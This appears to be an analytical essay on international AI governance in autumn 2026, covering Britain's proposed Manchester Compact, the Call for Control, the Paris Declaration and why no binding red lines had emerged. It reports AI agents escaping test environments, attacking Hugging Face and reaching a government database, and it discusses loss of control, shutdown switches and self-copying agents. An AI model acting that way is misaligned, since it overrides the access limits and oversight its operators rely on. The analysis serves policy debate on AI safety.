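On 30 November 2026 Burnham gave evidence to the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the chairs of the Commons select committees. Attackers had hit the computer systems of the Department for Work and Pensions the previous Friday. Burnham told the MPs that the speed and nature of the attack indicated the use of AI tools, according to the Liaison Committee's *Evidence from the Prime Minister* (2026).

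Burnham had also received a letter from the AI Security Institute. In an exchange transcribed in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), he read out the Institute's assessment that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", a judgement it called highly uncertain. He added that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined.

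His greatest concern was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human involvement. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he wanted nations to rally behind the principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". Britain would seek agreement on a "Manchester Compact" with four elements:

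| Element | Burnham's proposal | Still undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Control | AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in | How quickly and reliably people must be able to intervene |
| Transparency | Developers disclose what they know about risks and report incidents quickly | What counts as an incident, and the deadline for reporting it |
| Independent verification | Outside experts check whether developers are managing the risks | Whether the experts can demand evidence or stop a model |
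| AI for good | AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors | Who counts as a bad actor, and whether open-weight models are allowed |

Independent verification could change the most. Burnham told the MPs that experts might be "embedded within the AI labs", a detail missing from his office's summary. Byrne pointed out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence. Burnham replied that people at the leading labs, including Anthropic, were worried and had told him that intervention was needed. That is encouraging, but a company that welcomes intervention in general may still refuse to show an inspector its most valuable research.

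The fourth element, keeping powerful models away from bad actors, could be the hardest to agree on internationally. It is difficult to reconcile with publishing those models' weights, which China promotes.

#### The route through the G20

After the Miami summit in December, Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States, China and Russia. The AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed international standards before that summit. Burnham hopes to conclude the Compact at the Manchester summit in November 2027, almost eleven months after the Global Call's deadline. He acknowledged that governments might have to start putting safeguards in place sooner, according to Business Quarter.

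At home, Burnham will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. It can settle disputes between departments and bring the subject more of his attention, but it gives the government no new power over developers. The recent Budget provided another £500 million for frontier model testing, AI-powered cyber defences, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils.

Burnham has not said whether the Compact would be a treaty. G20 leaders normally issue political declarations by consensus, so one government could block the text or insist on weaker wording. In September, hours after Trump's UN speech against global control of AI, Burnham offered Britain as an "honest broker" for "a single set of global principles and standards", according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. In November, he called his proposals the start of a conversation about "global guardrails"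 and credited the word to Trump. He may have hoped this would make the proposals easier for Washington to accept.

### International principles before a domestic law

When asked about an AI bill, Burnham indicated that common international principles should come first. The best argument for this order is that British law has limited reach. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that companies based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models. If Britain alone imposed strict conditions, a developer could withhold its model from Britain and release it everywhere else. The Institute also relies on companies' goodwill for access, and a badly designed law could damage that goodwill. A country that wants to mediate between Washington, Brussels and Beijing also has some reason not to adopt one side's rules before the talks begin.

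These are better reasons for designing a law carefully than for waiting. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and other leading developers employ researchers and sell their products in Britain. The EU can already order a dangerous model off its market, whoever built it. A British law could also make access for testing more secure, since a company can end voluntary cooperation whenever a test becomes inconvenient.

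Waiting also weakens Britain's negotiating position, because Burnham is asking other governments to support rapid incident reporting and independent checks that British law does not require of AI developers. His Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, but he accepts that it does not fully address the wider problems of AI.

Britain helped to spread a red line in embryo research by legislating first. In 1990 Parliament banned growing human embryos in a laboratory for more than 14 days, and many other countries now apply the same limit without a treaty. AI is a harder case because companies are competing for much larger profits, but a British ban would still have given other governments a working example to copy. The government has no timetable for a bill, although ministers could draft one while diplomats negotiate.

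The voluntary approach also depends on close relations between officials and companies, more than a regulator with legal powers would. The government let Matt Clifford, who had helped to organise the Bletchley summit, stay on as chair of ARIA, a public research agency, while taking a senior role at Anthropic. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, asked how the government had assessed the conflict of interest before allowing this. Her questions did not establish any wrongdoing.

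### Is "humans must always keep control" a red line?

The word "always" makes Burnham's principle unconditional, like a red line, but "control" is too vague to show when someone has crossed it. If control means that an AI system never acts against its developer's intentions, the principle would forbid models already on sale. The Institute's directors told Burnham that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently behaves as intended, as Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*. Burnham cannot have meant to ban these models, since he also wants AI to transform healthcare and drive growth.

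His first element suggests a weaker meaning, in which people can notice a problem and step in. That standard may be too easy to meet. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI could argue that it had kept control because people eventually intervened, while Hugging Face could reasonably reply that control had failed as soon as the attack began. Putting a person in charge on paper would not be enough either. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that "the mere presence" of a human in an automated decision process does not amount to meaningful involvement.

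The principle also has no designated body to decide whether it has been breached. Burnham's independent experts could eventually do this, but he has not proposed what should happen if they find a breach. For now, "humans must always keep control" is a general principle from which governments could derive several red lines.

One of them could address the danger that worries Burnham most. Governments could bar developers from letting an AI system start training a more capable successor until named people had reviewed and approved the plan. Inspectors could check the approval records against the computing logs, and an unapproved training run would be a breach even if it harmed nobody. Governments would still have to define "more capable" and decide how thorough the review must be. The Institute could begin that work in the standards it has promised before the Miami summit.

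## The leaders' calls and declarations of autumn 2026

Within nine weeks in autumn 2026, groups of leaders issued three joint texts on frontier AI, and the UN Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI systems. Britain proposed its Manchester Compact a week after the last of them. The texts call for tests, common standards, incident reports and investment, but none is known to prohibit any system, use or behaviour.

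The leaders were reacting to a summer of break-ins by AI agents. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environments and attacked Hugging Face. In August, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot got around a British test environment. On 23 September, the day the Council met, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics, according to the Center on International Cooperation. Two days earlier, the UN's scientific panel had warned that current safeguards were "unravelling", as Aguirre (2026) noted in *Statement*. AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's annual debate, compared with five speeches four years earlier.

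| Event | Promised | Requested | To be explored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control, 21 September | Nothing specific | Testing by companies; common standards and shared incident reports | An international institution |
| Security Council meeting, 23 September | A British effort to agree on standards through the G20 | Licensing, incident reporting and a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons | – |
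| Paris Declaration, 9 November | A common evaluation framework, shutdown mechanisms and channels for whistleblowers | – | A mechanism for sharing incident reports |
| Bridgetown summit, 23 November | Nothing specific | Investment in the Global South; a UN risk framework within a year | – |

### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Norway and Finland led the Call for Control, which came out the day before the General Assembly's debate began. Finland's president published a list of 22 signatories. They represent 20 countries and the European Commission, since Finland's president and prime minister both signed. Some accounts give 21 or 22 countries, probably because they counted names.

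Eleven of the 20 countries, including South Africa, Kazakhstan and Iceland, had not signed the Seoul ministerial statement themselves. Kazakhstan had also signed the founding agreement of China's World AI Cooperation Organization in July, so governments can evidently join both efforts. The United States, China, the United Kingdom and France were not among the 20. The Call remained open to other leaders, but no later signatures are publicly known.

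The leaders' firmest statement is that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". Like Burnham, who stated a similar principle, they did not specify what would count as a loss of control. The three requests that follow are more practical.

The leaders' first request is for companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and to give evaluators enough access to assess the risks. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) described the Call as urging "binding safety measures". That is too strong. The leaders addressed this request to companies and did not promise to pass laws of their own, so a company could drop any test that it alone had made mandatory.

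A duty to test models before release would not have prevented OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face, because the attack happened during an evaluation. OpenAI could have counted that evaluation toward its compliance.

Second, the leaders asked governments and regional organisations to coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluations. Governments could start on most of this without a treaty.

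The Call's third and most ambitious request is for UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Under the Call, a developer whose model crossed a threshold could continue its work while governments met, whereas many company frameworks require the developer to add safeguards or stop.

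Such an institution could still be valuable. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites, and if a country breaks its commitments, the agency's board can report it to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions. An AI institution that verified test results and convened governments would provide the first part of a similar system, and governments could agree on consequences later.

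The Call does not specify who would set the thresholds. If the institution used developers' own thresholds, it might convene governments over one company's model and ignore an equally dangerous model from a company with a higher threshold. A possible first case came on 10 November, when Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. A working institution would have had to decide whether one company's forecast about its own future models justified convening governments.

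Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the leaders' statements but wanted every country to act immediately. He called for four measures that the leaders who signed the Call had not asked for: licences before companies develop or release advanced systems, criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm, the exclusion of unsafe companies from national markets, and a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, "in particular recursive self-improvement". Such a halt would be a red line, and governments could start by enacting it in their own countries.

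### The Security Council meeting of 23 September

France held the Council's presidency in September and convened the meeting at ministerial level, with its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, in the chair. France argued that AI was a matter for the Council because the technology was making expertise in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry available to more people, some of whom would use it to cause harm.

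The choice of forum mattered because the Council, unlike the General Assembly, can impose legal duties on all UN members. In 2004 it used this power in Resolution 1540, which requires every country to outlaw attempts by terrorists and other non-state actors to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The Council could, in principle, also require every country to stop AI developers from providing help with such weapons. But any of its five permanent members could veto such a resolution, and the September meeting was only a briefing.

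#### Five governments, four routes

Barrot compared AI to atomic energy and said "the international community must now regulate AI", according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). He wanted governments to write the rules within the UN, and argued that AI's capabilities should not grow faster than people's ability to understand and control the risks.

The United States rejected this the day after Trump's speech against global control of AI. Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said worries about control were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to create a new global governance structure. His objection applies to France's proposal and to Aguirre's, but a ban on one narrow use of AI would require neither a pause nor a new structure.

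China's ambassador, Fu Cong, devoted much of his speech to access. He said countries should be free to choose their AI technology, encouraged open-source development and warned against "digital hegemony". The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) notes that China does not oppose international oversight of AI within the UN framework. Fu also wanted technology companies to accept public regulation and oversight, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026).

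Fu's most specific limit concerned military AI. He said that countries should avoid an arms race, oppose the use of AI weapons in indiscriminate attacks, and "确保人类始终掌握最终决策权" (ensure that humans always hold the final power of decision), according to Xinhua's report of his speech. This resembles the understanding Bessent said Xi accepted in Shenzhen two months later. Fu's statement makes it more plausible that China accepts the principle, but it predates the Shenzhen conversation and so cannot confirm Bessent's account of it.

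According to Shang and Tan, Russia's deputy ambassador wanted each state to decide on its own controls and said that any international dialogue should be intergovernmental and based on consensus. Consensus would let any participant block a common rule, and strictly intergovernmental talks would give no formal role to the companies that build the systems, several of which had just briefed the Council.

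The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said the companies' leaders were right to warn that preventing disaster "cannot be left to them". He said Britain would use its presidency of the G20 to seek a single set of global standards. Burnham later developed this plan into the Manchester Compact. France and China preferred the UN, Britain chose the G20, Russia wanted national controls, and the United States opposed any new global structures.

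Liberia, an elected member of the Council, took a position closer to France's. Its ambassador, Lewis Brown, argued that the Council should not wait for a collapse before organising a collective defence, and that any technology affecting warfare and sovereignty was within its remit. He warned against both too much regulation and too little.

#### What the invited speakers asked for

The four invited speakers were Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN's scientific panel, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. Zhang had reported that representatives of the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot were also expected to brief the Council, but Shang and Tan do not list them among the speakers. All three companies represented are American, but any system for checking frontier models would also need Chinese developers to take part.

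Bengio told the Council that the dangers were "real and imminent" (BNN Bloomberg, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, 2026). He called for licensing of frontier AI (Stanciuc, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, 2026). Licensing would go further than the tests in the Call for Control, since a regulator could refuse permission after seeing a bad result. Bengio also wanted countries to agree on a definition of an AI incident, share incident reports, and promote technical methods that make AI safe by design.

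Sam Altman of OpenAI said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that people could align them, monitor them and keep them safe, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). If it were read strictly and enforced, this condition would stop much of the industry, including OpenAI, because no developer can yet ensure that its models always behave as intended. A looser reading would let each company decide for itself what counted as strong evidence.

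However, Altman told the Council that the most important of these decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone". He suggested international cooperation through common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, fast and accurate incident reports, and secure channels for governments and technical experts to warn each other of new vulnerabilities.

Clément Delangue, whose company Hugging Face was the victim of the July attack, asked for mandatory sharing of full agent traces, which are detailed records of what an AI agent did. These would let outsiders work out how an attack unfolded. He thought the greatest danger was an unequal distribution of powerful AI among companies, countries, attackers and defenders, and he objected to using science-fiction imagery to frighten people.

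#### Amodei's case for narrow agreements

Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave the Council an actual prohibition to consider. He suggested that governments start with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also asked for:

- ways for states to assess frontier models and verify that others were keeping their commitments;
- common global standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control;
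- a system for notifying governments of incidents that affect global security.

A ban on this one use should be easier to agree on than most AI rules. Almost every country has joined the Biological Weapons Convention, no legitimate business would lose sales, and a year earlier Trump had offered to help enforce the Convention with AI. Governments would not need to settle their disputes over open-source models or chip exports first.

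The ban's effect would depend on its wording. Xinhua reported that Amodei wanted to prohibit "the use of AI to develop biological weapons". For governments, such a ban would add little to the Convention, which already forbids them to develop these weapons by any method. It would also allow a company to sell a dangerous model until someone misused it. ABC News reported that he asked leaders to agree on "not letting AI build biological weapons". This could require developers to ensure that their models refused to help or lacked the ability. Regulators could then find a breach through testing, before anyone was hurt.

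Amodei proposed a ban for biological weapons but standards, tests and notifications for loss of control, even though he warned that badly managed AI could threaten humanity as a whole. The difference is partly technical, since people know much better what a biological weapon is than what a loss of control looks like. But a ban on AI help with pathogens would cost Anthropic almost nothing, while a ban on AI that improves AI would prohibit the core of its business plan.

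No government is known to have taken up the proposed ban at the meeting. Diplomats had a draft idea that the United States, China and Russia would have found awkward to oppose in principle, but the texts that followed in November did not include it.

### The Paris Declaration of 9 November

Nine governments and nine companies signed the Paris Declaration, whose text is on Government.nl. The governments were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

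The absences considerably limit what the Declaration can achieve. The United States and China did not sign, nor did Google, Meta, xAI, Amazon or any Chinese developer. The British government signed, but the country's most important AI company, London-based Google DeepMind, did not. Only five of the 20 countries behind the Call for Control signed, and Germany and the European Commission were among those that did not. The reasons are not public, and some may not have signed only because they did not attend.

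Britain, France, Anthropic and OpenAI signed the Declaration, which goes further than the Call for Control in that companies made their own promises alongside governments.

#### Evaluation

The signatories committed to establishing a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, particularly those of cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and loss of control. They also agreed to publish their evaluation results in a standard format, leaving out sensitive findings, and to create a public repository that could contain testing tools and results. These measures would make it easier to compare different companies' claims about the same danger.

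However, shared tests do not set a common limit, and the Declaration specifies no score or ability at which a model must be kept off the market.

Developers' duty to cooperate with outside evaluators is also weak. They will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that already restricts evaluators' access could argue that its restrictions are an existing practice.

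In another, much stricter-sounding clause, the signatories committed to ensuring "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities have established or recognised, under those authorities' oversight and with independent evaluation. The clause supports such standards where they exist. But Britain has no binding standards for frontier models, and the US Congress has not passed any, so OpenAI and Anthropic would currently have few to comply with in either country.

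#### Shutdown mechanisms

Developers promised to install emergency switches that can stop any model operations "within their control", including those of models in training or used only by the company's own staff. This commitment addresses the summer's incidents better than tests before release would, because it covers models that a company has not yet sold. It is also specific enough for an inspector to check. OpenAI says it already has such a system.

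The promise covers the ability to stop a model but does not specify when a company must do so. A developer with a working off switch could let its agents keep running after they entered another company's network because the experiment was producing useful data. That would be reckless, but it would not clearly break the promise.

The words "within their control" create a second gap. Mistral, Black Forest Labs and others publish the weights of some of their models, and they cannot switch off copies that customers run. Developers also could not switch off an agent that had copied itself to an outside server, even though people would most want to stop it then.

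Developers acknowledged the risk of "abliteration" in open-weight models, a technique that removes a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. They did not promise to withhold the weights of models that would be dangerous without safeguards.

The day after it signed the Declaration, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. The Declaration required a working shutdown mechanism, but did not require Anthropic to slow down or ask a government for permission to continue.

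#### Incident reporting

The Declaration's third set of commitments opens by committing all signatories to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems, but the details are weaker. The signatories "recognize the value" of agreeing on how to classify incidents and of sharing timely information about serious cyber incidents and losses of control. They will also explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help and what it should cover. The Declaration sets no deadline for a report and does not list incidents that companies must disclose.

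The Australian case suggests why a deadline would be useful. The News International carried a report that Australia learned of the intrusion by OpenAI's agent only months later. Notice that is timely under one government's definition can be late under another's, so the common classification would have to come before any serious enforcement.

Governments made a firmer promise on whistleblowers, committing to offer secure and confidential channels through which employees and others can report systemic risks without legal or professional retaliation. In Britain, these channels could help make up for the lack of mandatory reports if someone in government has the expertise and power to act on what employees disclose.

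The signatories also recognised that the law should clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders, but they did not choose a rule. If AI agents trained in California disabled a hospital in Oslo, the hospital would still need to work out whom to sue and in which country's courts.

### Bridgetown and the request for a framework within a year

Two weeks later, Barbados hosted the Special Summit on AI Safety in its capital, Bridgetown. The closing text, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, is mainly a request for money. It urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, Xinhua reported. Participants also proposed regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips that train and run AI models, so that every country would have a basic level of computing power.

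Investment and safety are connected when international rules depend on evaluations, because a country without the computers or specialists to test a large model has to trust the developer or another government. The Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, thus had good reason to want every country to be able to test AI as well as build and use it. Prohibitions are easier for poorer countries to adopt at first, since a government can vote to outlaw AI help with biological weapons without owning advanced chips, but it would still need outside help to detect violations.

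Mottley said participants had also urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control, and called for stronger institutions to manage AI risks. These appeals are close to the first and third requests in the Call for Control, but they add no limit on what developers may build.

At the close of the summit, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent and credible oversight. He wanted the framework to be "globally inclusive", according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). He also wanted countries to share an understanding of emerging risks, have independent ways to evaluate powerful systems, and be more open about serious incidents and near misses.

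The reference to near misses is a useful addition. Aviation authorities have long collected reports of planes that almost collided, because investigators can learn from them before anyone dies. Under California's AI law, a large break-in can go unreported if nobody is hurt. A framework that included near misses would have covered the attack on Hugging Face and smaller escapes that a developer contained in time.

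Guterres asked for a way to manage risks, and his reported remarks did not list anything that AI must never do. In July, he had made red lines one of his four priorities for the Geneva Dialogue. In his September farewell address to world leaders, he called for "responsible pacing" of AI. States could still add prohibitions to the framework, but a framework without them would also meet his request.

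Guterres will not be in office to negotiate it, because his ten years as Secretary-General end on 31 December 2026. That is also the Global Call's deadline, while his own deadline is in November 2027, the month of the planned G20 summit in Manchester. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes his departure as coming at a critical moment for AI governance.

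His successor will also need governments to agree on where to negotiate. The second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, is the obvious UN meeting to start at, but its mandate is to seek "common understandings". Governments chose that phrase in 2025 when they dropped a promise to negotiate a declaration, so a framework with binding limits would need a new General Assembly decision or separate talks among willing states.

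## Why no binding agreement had emerged by December 2026

The table applies the four questions of the first section to each of the ten responses.

| Response | Who sets the limit | What it covers | Who decides on a breach | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Each company | Severe risks that the company selects | The company | Damage to its reputation |
| Developers' threshold policies | Each developer | Dangerous abilities | The developer, sometimes with outside review | Safeguards or a pause, under rules it can rewrite |
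| Laws on frontier developers | Mostly the developer | Severe risks from the most capable models | State attorneys general or the European Commission | Fines; in the EU, possible withdrawal of the model |
| UN General Assembly resolutions | Member states | Uses that cannot comply with human rights law | Nobody | Nothing |
| United States | No international limit accepted | Crimes under existing law | Prosecutors and courts | Prosecution |
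| China | The state | Banned content; loss of control only in guidance | Chinese regulators | They can block a product over its content |
| European Union | EU legislators | Ten harmful practices | National authorities | Fines of up to 7 percent of turnover |
| United Kingdom | G20 governments, if they agree | Human control of AI | Independent experts, as proposed | Undecided |
| US-China talks | The two presidents, by the American account | Major military actions started by AI | Nobody outside the two governments | Nothing announced |
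| Leaders' declarations of autumn 2026 | Nobody yet | Testing, shutdown switches and incident reports | Nobody | Nothing specified |

Only the EU's bans and China's content rules combine a prohibition written by a public authority, someone outside the company who judges compliance, and a penalty. Neither covers a general-purpose model that helps with biological weapons or an AI system that escapes control. Limits have been firmest where a government or the EU's legislators could impose them without anyone else's agreement. The Council of Europe's treaty is binding, but each party decides what, if anything, to ban.

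### Rivalry between the United States and China

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) from the London think tank Chatham House, puts competition between the United States and China first among the obstacles. Each hopes that superintelligence would give it an advantage no rival could match, and fears that the other will build it first. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, writes that if American developers slowed down while China continued, Washington could lose its strategic lead, and that Beijing faces the same risk in reverse.

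Rivalry between the United States and China explains why neither government has offered to give up anything of much value. It doesn't fully explain why China supports oversight within the UN while the United States rejects it. It also doesn't explain why governments that are not rivals have no agreement. Nine of them signed the Paris Declaration without the United States or China, and they could have banned something among themselves. They may have thought a ban pointless without the countries where most leading developers are based, but more than 120 governments signed the 1997 treaty against landmines without the United States, Russia or China.

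### Weak verification

A government that cannot check what its rival is doing has a reason to reject limits on its own AI. A simple game-theory model shows how good the checks need to be.

#### A game of restraint

Suppose two states agree to restrain themselves. Each gains 3 if both comply and 1 if both race. If one secretly breaks the agreement while the other keeps it, the first gains 4 and the other gets 0. Without checks, each state does better by breaking the agreement, because it gets 4 instead of 3 if the other complies and 1 instead of 0 if the other cheats. Both therefore race and end up with 1, although both would have preferred 3.

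If the other side detects a breach with probability *p*, and a cheater who is caught loses *L*, cheating is worth 4 − *pL* on average. Compliance is worth 3, so restraint can hold only if *pL* is at least 1.

| What happens to a cheater who is caught | Loss | Probability of detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| The rival starts racing in time, and the cheater's gain falls from 4 to 1 | 3 | 33 percent |
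| The same, plus sanctions worth 2 | 5 | 20 percent |
| The rival reacts slowly, and the gain falls only to 2 | 2 | 50 percent |
| The rival reacts too late, and the gain falls only to 3.5 | 0.5 | No probability is enough |

Detection therefore has to come early enough for the other state to respond, though it doesn't have to be nearly certain. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) similarly argues that if chips were monitored in close to real time, a cheater would have little chance to build a large lead before its rival noticed, unless it could do something decisive within hours.

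*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) works through a fuller version with similar payoffs, in which a leading country and a follower six months behind agree to pause. At the start, a 32 percent chance of catching the follower in time is enough to deter it by making cheating a bad bet, but a follower that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 percent of the time.

The agreement in Gan's model also gets harder to keep over time. Both countries keep accumulating chips during the pause, so a secret programme would need 12 months to catch up at the start but less than six after two years. As that time shrinks, the countries need more monitoring, which eventually costs more than they gain from cooperating. With Gan's illustrative numbers, this happens after about 19 months. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries never sign, and if it costs half as much, the agreement can last at least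 31 months. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, which is too little time for an agreement to work at the original monitoring cost.

Both models leave out a lot:

- **Belief in the danger.** Mutual restraint is worth 3 only to a government that thinks racing is dangerous. A sceptical one may prefer to race even with perfect checks.
- **The cost of openness.** Inspectors might learn secrets as well as check compliance. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that China cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights.
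- **Mistakes.** A false alarm could end an agreement that both sides were keeping.
- **Other players.** Companies and third countries also make choices, and anyone can copy an open-weight model.
- **Repetition.** States that expect to deal with each other for decades have more to lose by cheating once, which makes restraint easier.

They also treat all limits alike, although some are much more tempting to break than others. A state would gain very little by letting its companies' chatbots help strangers make nerve gas. If breaking the agreement were worth 3.1 instead of 4, and getting caught still reduced that to 1, a 5 percent chance of detection would be enough to deter a state from breaking it.

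#### What inspectors could check today

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to check compliance with rules on large-scale AI. Whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and ordinary intelligence work need relatively little preparation, though nobody knows how well they would work against a determined state. The other three methods rely on security features inside chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure power use and similar signals. States could probably get around these three methods until researchers make substantial progress.

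Governments could begin verifying an agreement through inspections, without waiting for new technical tools. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates visits to data centres as "currently deployable", although they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that physical access can often substitute for technical tools that do not exist yet. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all the data entering and leaving a group of AI chips, though someone would still have to decide whether the recorded activity broke the rules.

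Inspectors also need to know where to go. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that outsiders can find most undisguised sites with the computing power of at least 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. A site that size draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that is visible in satellite images. Smaller sites are harder to identify, because the cooling units for 1,000 chips look like those on a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

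A site with as many as 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape notice if a state deliberately hid it. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest but might leave around a million unaccounted for. Governments could therefore check a limit on the largest training runs much better than a limit on smaller ones, but the computing power needed for dangerous abilities is falling.

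#### Treaties with and without verification

Past treaties weaken the claim that poor verification prevents agreement. Governments banned biological weapons in 1972 with no effective way to check compliance. In 1996 they adopted a treaty banning all nuclear tests. Its monitoring network of more than 300 stations identified all six North Korean tests, according to *From Particles to Policy* (2026). Yet the treaty has still not entered into force, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it.

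The difficulty of verification also cannot explain why governments have not adopted the limits that are easiest to check. Any government can test whether a model on sale will help with a biological weapon, without inspecting a data centre. Models that developers keep for internal use are harder to check. But after Anthropic's chief executive suggested a ban on AI-made biological weapons to the Security Council, nobody took up even a version that covered only models on sale.

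### Lines too vague to judge

Some advocates accept that red lines are hard to define. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* gives the example of a ban on "power-seeking" by AI. A system that obtains more computing power might be trying to finish a harmless task faster or preparing to resist its owners, and the act looks the same in both cases.

The talks on autonomous weapons suggest that vagueness is often a result of political disagreement rather than its cause. Bruun and colleagues describe long arguments about whether the description of such weapons should include the word "lethal", and whether a weapon must identify its own targets to count. They conclude that these "seemingly technical disagreements" reflect what each state wants to keep outside a future agreement. Governments can write precise rules when they want to. The EU, for example, banned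 AI tools for undressing people in photographs within eight months of the first proposal.

Making red lines precise creates a different problem. Advocates of red lines concede that developers probably cannot prove that today's language models will never cross a given line, because people keep finding ways around the safeguards. A clear rule that no model may ever help with a biological weapon could therefore take every leading model off the market. Governments might avoid such a rule because they understand that consequence.

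### Consensus rules and crowded forums

Wilkinson and colleagues warn that negotiating by consensus at the UN reduces texts to the lowest common denominator. The best evidence comes from the talks on autonomous weapons, which governments have held in Geneva for more than a decade under rules that let any participant block a decision. The latest round ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate binding rules, as Mills (2026) reported in *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028*. More than 100 countries wanted such rules, but Russia, the United States and Israel opposed them. The participants agreed only to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028.

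However, the majority could have pursued a treaty outside Geneva. The General Assembly can act by vote, and the governments that banned landmines and cluster munitions left the UN forum to do it. Most governments still preferred to stay in Geneva in 2025, probably because a treaty without the main military powers would leave out the countries most likely to build the weapons. If so, the powerful states' objection would be the main obstacle even without consensus rules.

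The number of meetings is a smaller problem. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) lists a UN dialogue, two other UN gatherings in Geneva, a world conference in Shanghai and a series of Asia-Pacific meetings, all in July. A small foreign ministry cannot send specialists to all of them, but a country can take part in several efforts at once. Kazakhstan has joined the Call for Control, China's AI organisation and Pax Silica, and has a seat on a UN-backed commission on AI, though none of the four required it to prohibit anything.

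### Developing countries' priority for access

In consultations before the UN's Geneva dialogue, governments ranked building AI capacity first, while nearly every other group of participants ranked safety first, according to Brookings. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) points out that advanced chips and AI capabilities are concentrated mainly in the United States and China. Wilkinson and colleagues add that countries that depend on these two are less inclined to want strict rules.

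This helps to explain what the UN texts discuss, but it doesn't show that developing countries would block a prohibition. Lesotho, Mozambique and Sierra Leone were among 42 states that said in September 2025 they were ready to negotiate an instrument on autonomous weapons. South Africa signed the Call for Control.

### Company influence

Companies know more about frontier models than governments do, and they have much more money. Wilkinson and colleagues compare the £100 million that Britain committed to its AI institute over two years with a forecast that the largest cloud companies would make $527 billion in capital investments in 2026. They also cite a report that the digital industry's annual spending on lobbying in Brussels rose by more than half in four years.

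The clearest case of influence is in New York, where lobbyists helped remove a ban on releasing dangerous models. No similarly direct influence on an international text is publicly known. Companies do take part in many of the international discussions. For example, the heads of Nvidia and Amazon serve with presidents and prime ministers on the UN-backed commission that Kazakhstan joined. But the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked for common standards at the Security Council.

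The government sometimes wants fewer limits on AI than the companies do. In June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security that, according to Brookings, orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly restrict how the government uses their products. Lobbying cannot explain that order, so the administration has its own reasons for disliking limits on AI.

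### Substitutes that lower demand for a treaty

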